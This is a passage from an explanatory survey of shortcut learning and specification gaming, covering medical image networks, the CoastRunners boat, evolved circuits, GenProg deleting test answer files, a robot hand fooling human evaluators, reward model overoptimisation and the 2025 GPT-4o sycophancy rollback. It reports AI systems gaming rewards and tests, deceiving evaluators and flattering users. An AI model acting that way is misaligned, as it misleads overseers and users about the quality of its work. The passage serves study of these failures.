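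The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH. Consider a rule that calls every Mount Sinai patient ill and every NIH patient healthy. The joint test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At those rates, about 2,870 of the 3,140 pneumonia cases are from Mount Sinai, so the rule catches 91.5% of them. It also wrongly flags about 5,520 of the 27,310 patients without pneumonia, or 20.2%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is

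$$\frac{1 + 0.915 - 0.202}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind, which never looks at a lung.

Identifying the hospital also helps a network that uses evidence from the lungs. Suppose a shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this shadow has a 61% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai but only 3.5% at NIH. A network that gives the same probability at both hospitals will have a higher loss than one that identifies the hospital first.

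A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But in the NIH images that the researchers examined, most regions of the picture were each enough to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the emergency department and the wards used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

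To test whether the disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Balancing the rates therefore removed almost all of the gap, by lowering the first score and raising the Indiana score. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

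### Why networks learn shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts by sorting the rules a network could learn. Only some rules fit the training data, and fewer still work on new examples from the same source. Researchers usually stop testing there, but a shortcut passes that test as easily as the intended rule. The difference appears only on data from a source where the clue no longer predicts the answer. They call a test on such data *out-of-distribution*. For the pneumonia network, new patients at Mount Sinai and NIH were the usual test, and patients at Indiana were the out-of-distribution test.

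Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can learn to detect grass and then miss a cow on a beach. A much larger collection of photographs doesn't solve this if most of its cows are on grass too. A classifier is trained only to separate the categories in its data, so any feature that separates them will do. A commonly used loss also provides little training signal for further learning once a simple predictor works. What counts as simple depends on the network's architecture, the data, the loss and the optimisation method, and may differ from what a person would find simple.

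Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. People readily assume that an animal or a network that performs like a person must also work like one. The researchers advise ruling out a shortcut before crediting a network with a higher ability.

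### Shortcuts in recent models

Recent image networks still pick up traces of the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 widely used networks. They masked the central 95% of each photograph to hide most of its content, then tried to predict the camera's manufacturer from the network's encoding. Accuracy was above 20% for every network trained on images paired with text, and above 30% for some of them, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers. Traces of the camera or of image compression improved object recognition when they were associated with the right category and worsened it when they were associated with a wrong one.

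In pathology, developers train large general-purpose networks (foundation models) on microscope slides of tissue. Laboratories differ in their stains, scanners and procedures. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that their encodings revealed the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these models misidentified a cancer, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports on a later comparison of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better. Correcting both the stains and the encodings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

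*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* isolates the mechanism using two kinds of lung cancer. When the training slides from a centre showed only one kind, the classifier made almost no errors on that kind at that centre and more errors on the other kind. The same happened with three network architectures.

Models that answer written questions about an image can also use the question itself as a shortcut. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual tests without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions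 came from the same collection as the training questions, so they shared the same patterns.

Low accuracy without an image can also be a good sign. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models without images on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed required them. Several models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer.

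Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked eight systems whether an X-ray showed a given condition, then repeated the question with an X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes to every question. Four systems did use the image, but they changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

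*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits X-rays to add signs of a chosen disease. The paper shows that many networks treat signs of one disease as evidence for another, and that including the edited X-rays in training removes this shortcut.

### When a predictive clue is a mistake

One can fairly object that using a clue that predicts the answer is no error, because the clue is evidence. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai data, and a doctor would take that into account. Geirhos and colleagues themselves write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

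The pneumonia results count against much of this objection. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to tell one Mount Sinai patient from another, and knowing the hospital doesn't help with that. Within Mount Sinai, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805, about the same as the 0.802 of the network trained there alone. Most of the rise to 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. The clue was useless in Indiana, where the networks that had learned to rely on it in the engineered experiment did worse than the balanced one. The clue also partly reflected labeling rather than disease, since Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

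Testing a network on data from another hospital will not expose every shortcut. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, warns that results will look too good if the validation data have the same link between scanner and diagnosis as the training data. Some links exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with a drain and 0.770 on those without. They found a much smaller gap in the newer MedCLIP, 0.840 against 0.812. They also found signs that a drain made MedCLIP more confident, but some of their drain labels were wrong.

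A network that identifies collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains could do well at any hospital that treats the condition with them. Zech and colleagues point out that it might still miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain. Exposing this shortcut requires testing on X-rays of untreated patients, which can come from the hospital that supplied the training data.

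## Early game agents and evolved circuits that missed the task

The image networks could only use clues already in their pictures or their software. A game-playing program can also steer towards situations that score well. An evolving circuit can use anything in the room that affects its output.

### A boat that did not finish its race

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The AI company OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games for reinforcement learning, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

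OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a trained agent that drove its boat into an isolated lagoon and repeatedly turned in a large circle, timing its movement to knock down the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

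An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, a clean lap takes 100 seconds, and finishing ends the run. The lap earns 4,000 points, or 40 per second. A circle in the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 300 points, or 30 per second. Racing earns points faster, but the boat can't score after it finishes. In a run of 160 seconds, the circling boat makes 16 circles and earns 4,800 points, 20% more than the lap. A bonus of 1,000 points for finishing would make the lap worth more, but not in a run of 200 seconds, where circling earns 6,000 points and the lap with its bonus earns 5,000.

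Reinforcement learning usually counts later points for less, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every second of delay. If the points arrive steadily and the circling never ends, the two policies are worth

$$\text{lap} = 40 \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^{100}}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \text{circling} = \frac{30}{1 - \gamma}$$

The lap is worth more than circling only if $\gamma^{100}$ is below a quarter, or $\gamma$ is below about 0.986. At 0.98 the lap is worth 1,735 and circling 1,500, while at 0.99 the values are 2,536 and 3,000. On these numbers, only a short-sighted agent would finish the race. Circling was therefore not a failure of learning, because finishing was the worse choice under the reward.

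Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a case of bad *reward shaping*, which means giving some reward on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number attached to each situation $s$, such as how far along the course the boat is. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, a move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and a circle through three points adds up to nothing:

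$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_0) - \Phi(s_2)] = 0$$

The boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Targets that reappear pay on every pass.

OpenAI suggested that an agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or learn the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games. It also thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It warned that these methods could fail too. For example, an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where it was serious.

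### A circuit that relied on unconnected cells

Twenty years earlier, evolutionary search had produced an odder result in hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought it could not be done. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, and each cell reacts within about 5 billionths of a second, while even the faster tone repeats only every tenth of a millisecond.

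A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, and the search began with 50 random strings. The software loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the output. Apart from some calibration constants, the fitness was

$$\text{fitness} = |\bar{V}_{1} - \bar{V}_{10}|$$

where $\bar{V}_{1}$ and $\bar{V}_{10}$ are the average output voltages during the low and the high tones. The constants mattered more than one might expect. Without them, a quirk of the measuring equipment gave a small positive score to circuits that simply passed their input through, and the search could not get past these useless designs. Thompson set the constants so that such circuits scored zero.

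The software then used the ranking to produce the next generation. It kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents drawn at random, with odds that favoured high ranks, so the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. Most offspring mixed the bits of two parents, and each had 2.7 random changes on average. The procedure did not examine how a circuit worked. If a change separated the two voltages a little further, the string left more offspring, whether the cause was a logical connection or a stray electrical effect between neighbours.

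The best of the first 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the behaviour looked perfect except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson froze more and more cells' outputs at constant values, keeping each change that did not harm the circuit. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some had no connected path to the circuit's output, so by the circuit's logic they could not affect it. Yet freezing one of them, whose own output led nowhere, severely damaged the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not determine which.

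Engineers who design digital circuits follow strict rules, such as using a common clock, so that they can ignore effects like these. Thompson deliberately dropped the rules to see what the silicon could do without them. His circuit did the task he set, so it is not a case of objective gaming, although it used a channel that the chip's makers had not meant to provide.

However, the circuit depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the experiment's 10 °C temperature range, but its output flickered when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new place, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply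 voltages, so that evolution would favor circuits that worked across those conditions.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a search in which the score and the task did come apart. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own, with a frequency of 25 kHz. The parts were ten transistors on a board full of programmable switches. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise:

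$$\text{fitness} = a + k \, \frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}} \, \bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 readings in 2 milliseconds, and $k$ is a constant. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest rewards a steady frequency. If $f$ was 60 Hz or less, the circuit's score was only $a$. With this rule, Layzell had anticipated and excluded one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

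Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but when the researchers checked them with an oscilloscope, they found weak signals with unstable frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement for the circuits to score well.

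The formula does not distinguish a signal the circuit generates from one it picks up, so a received signal can score almost as well as a real oscillation. Suppose the frequency of a received signal averages 24 kHz and the ratio of its lowest to its highest reading is 0.95. The bracket gives 24, and multiplying by the ratio gives 22.8, while a perfect oscillator gets 25. The search had in effect built an aerial from the circuit board's copper tracks. The tracks led to an open switch, whose very high resistance made such circuits so sensitive that the output voltage of many of them rose when someone held a hand nearby.

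Bird and Layzell also mention that some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through the instrument. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A simulation that included the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate.

They were pleased with the radio because they study how new senses arise. They considered it only the second device to have built its own sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argue that no simulation could have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences a simulated circuit can respond to, and nobody would have included the computers across the room.

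### False readings from a simulator, a test and a camera

Evolved programs can also exploit errors in a simulation. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control program for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. He found no fault in the search, so he checked the simulator. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number too big for that space can roll over to zero. In a 16-bit space, for instance, 65,535 plus 1 gives 0. The evolved programs braked so hard that the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. It then calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

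Krakovna and colleagues argue that this bug is one form of a wider problem, false assumptions about the setting, which can also affect real systems. For example, the designer of a real traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security flaws, and a capable enough agent might find one.

GenProg repairs programs by evolution, and its fitness function counted how many tests a repaired program passed. Some tests compared the program's output with correct answers in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the test gave full marks to every program. In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted.

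People judging an agent's behaviour can be misled in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written reward with human judgement. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. With about 900 choices and less than an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula.

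OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also reports a failure. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a simple camera, a point at sideways distance $x$ and depth $z$ appears at a position proportional to $x/z$. A hand 10 cm to the side and 1 metre away therefore appears at the same spot as a ball 20 cm to the side and 2 metres away, since both ratios are 0.1. The evaluators could not see the gap between the hand and the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth.

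More feedback of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the evaluators misjudged what they saw. More feedback does help when the reward model is at fault, as Christiano and colleagues found with the video game Pong. In their experiment, a program that knew the true score stood in for the human judges. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training.

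### Where the anecdotes come from

Most of these stories reached a wider audience through collections. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits". The contributors of the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Many would have gone unrecorded without the collection, because a researcher who finds such a bug normally fixes it and publishes the experiment that worked.

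Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples started in 2018 with 30 entries from earlier lists, and anyone could propose more through an online form. Krakovna checked whether each entry showed gaming or only a surprising solution. By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna says it has over 70 and calls the evidence for specification gaming strong.

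The list is strong evidence that gaming happens in very different kinds of system, but it does not show how often. Sixty cases could come from 600 training runs or from 6 million, and people do not submit runs in which the system did what its designers intended. The true number of cases is also unknown, because people missed some and fixed others without reporting them. The list may grow only because more people have heard of it. Lehman and colleagues write that misjudged fitness functions are probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises researchers, but that compares them with other surprises, not with experiments that went to plan. Bird and Layzell do give a total, 10 working oscillators in 20 runs, but they do not say how many of the other 10 runs produced radios.

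Stories also change in retelling. The 2018 collection, which Thompson did not co-author, says his circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but his own paper reports perfect operation over a 10 °C range. The evidence for the robot hand is one paragraph and a short animation in OpenAI's announcement. Krakovna and colleagues credit the animation to the research paper, whose main text does not mention the hand.

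For decades teachers have told students an unsourced story about an army neural network that seemed to spot tanks in photographs, until someone noticed that it was detecting the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers many contradictory versions, going back to 1992. The network detects cloud in some, the angle of the shadows in another, and the way the film was developed in a third. The essay concludes that the events probably never happened, and traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The AI Incident Database nevertheless files the story under Incident 29, where the text of *Report 422* is that same essay.

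The essay also describes how a true story was later misreported. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow in the picture to tell wolves from dogs, to see whether people would notice the fault. A year later an article presented the network's mistake as accidental.

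## Language models optimised against a learned judge

The simulated robot that learned backflips got its reward from a network that predicted people's choices between video clips. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

### From comparisons to a reward

People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

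$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person picks A. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Over thousands of choices, training raises the scores of the kinds of answer that people tend to pick.

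Developers can use the finished reward model as the grader in reinforcement learning. They can also leave the language model unchanged and use *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger $n$ means more optimisation pressure, because the answer is selected from more candidates.

### KL divergence

Optimisation changes which answers come out. The usual measure of the change is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

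$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}$$

For each answer $y$, the fraction is how many times likelier the new policy is to give that answer than the old one. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this fraction over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if the policies are the same. If the new policy always gives one answer, which the old policy gave once in 100 attempts, the KL divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 using natural logarithms. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise KL divergence in the reward to keep the model close to where it started.

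For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, which crowds towards 1. The divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

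This gives 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

### A large model in place of people

Finding out when a reward model stops being a good guide requires human judgements of answers at many levels of optimisation, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They always labelled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one, and used these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

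The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it later backfires. The square root makes sense because the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence grows roughly as $\log n$. Early gains are therefore nearly proportional to $d$.

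Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the later fall in the gold score to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the proxy may reward length itself, and optimisation will then keep lengthening answers after the extra words stop helping. Bell-curve noise in the proxy's scores, independent of quality, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not make it fall. Heavy-tailed errors, where a few are enormous, can behave differently.

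### Where best-of-n peaks

The gold score stops rising where the slope of the best-of-n formula is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\max} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives $n \approx 147$.

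| Answers per prompt, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. The decline is also slow. With these values, the gold score returns to zero only at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt.

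Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than if they had fitted it afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It cannot hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to reach the same scores. Best-of-n picks from answers the starting model writes, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last and can also change the answers in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores,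 although the gold score peaked higher under reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, but the choice of formula is less certain here because a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

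### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave better gold scores when the amount of training data was fixed, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, so the whole improvement came from $\beta$. In the best-of-n example, halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ unchanged would double the peak score and move the peak from 147 answers to about 24 million.

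Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and overoptimisation was no worse in the larger one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though it gained less because its answers were better to begin with.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

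Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of the possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces limits the gain, so once the information in the comparisons sets that limit, moving further from the starting model does not help. If $p$ is 0.01, the gain is at most $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

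They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Each proxy's highest achievable gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the gold model's choices.

### What a gold model cannot show

Using a gold model in place of human judges makes the experiment affordable but leaves out part of the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that people's choices can differ from what they want, as when people approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but a real system also has a gap between human judgements and the intended goal. The proxy and gold models were both built on GPT-3, so they may have shared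 errors that the comparison could not reveal.

One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, a small proxy selected "A sponge". With $n = 100$, it selected an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it selected a description of a pothole. The gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge, though most people would say the riddle had been solved at $n = 10$. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

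### Running a program instead of rating it

Computer programs can be judged objectively by running them. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used tiny programs made from six arithmetic operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. Each task had a hidden target program, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The execution check ran the candidates and selected the one with the highest true score. The learned verifier was a simple statistical model that predicted the score without running the program, using its length and which operations and adjacent pairs of operations it contained.

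A random program scored 0.079 on average. Selection by execution improved steadily to 0.83 at $n = 2{,}048$. Selection by the learned verifier peaked near $n = 512$ and fell to 0.10 at $n = 2{,}048$, even though the scores the verifier assigned kept rising.

The first curve had to rise because the check was the true score. The shape of the second depends on the verifier and the task. In a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs, a similarly weak verifier levelled off at about 0.19 without a clear decline. A stronger one was still improving at $n = 4{,}096$, where it reached 0.36. A learned judge therefore does not always lead to a collapse within the tested range.

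Reddy and Karmakar also compared language models as judges of Python code. For each number of candidate answers, $n$, they divided the true score of the judge's choice by the true score of the best candidate. For the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, this ratio fell from 0.84 at $n = 2$ to 0.73 at $n = 32$ on one set of exercises. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance.

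Their experiment closest to ordinary training used reinforcement learning on a small language model that wrote Python. The reward came from a simple reward model that was fitted once and never updated. The average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62 over 400 steps. The score from actually running the code peaked at 0.62 and ended at 0.06, by which time the language model was writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (words or parts of words). A comparison run rewarded for real test results also declined, from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46, so the faulty reward probably does not explain the whole collapse. These figures come from one run of each kind.

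### Legal essays without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. Their judge was a fixed formula instead of a learned model, which makes it easy to see what training rewarded:

$$r = 1.0\,c + 0.7\,l + 0.3\,w$$

The terms stand for the numbers of citations, legal expressions and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at 3. The model's instructions were to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

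| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. In one example, the untrained model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about what happens to a contract when one clause is invalid and never answered the question. Accuracy was higher among the remaining answers, but this means little because there were only about 35 of them.

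Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and argue mathematically that never answering is the best policy under such a reward. But under their formula, a long essay scores the same with or without an answer line. The length limit seems to explain the missing answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens, or about 190 words, but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which would cut off an answer due at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to tell the two apart, but they have not yet done so.

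They had also designed a warning score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, the score was close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it could not separate good responses from bad ones.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update days later because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had already published guidelines telling its models not to do this.

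According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the shift stronger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

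Users soon posted examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports that ChatGPT praised a business idea for selling excrement on a stick and told one user they were a divine messenger. When another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results of its standard evaluations were generally good, but none of those it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the user data were favourable. It finished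 the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test of approval will show an improvement whether or not the advice is good. Sahoo and Shenk's warning score likewise shared a weakness with what it was meant to check.

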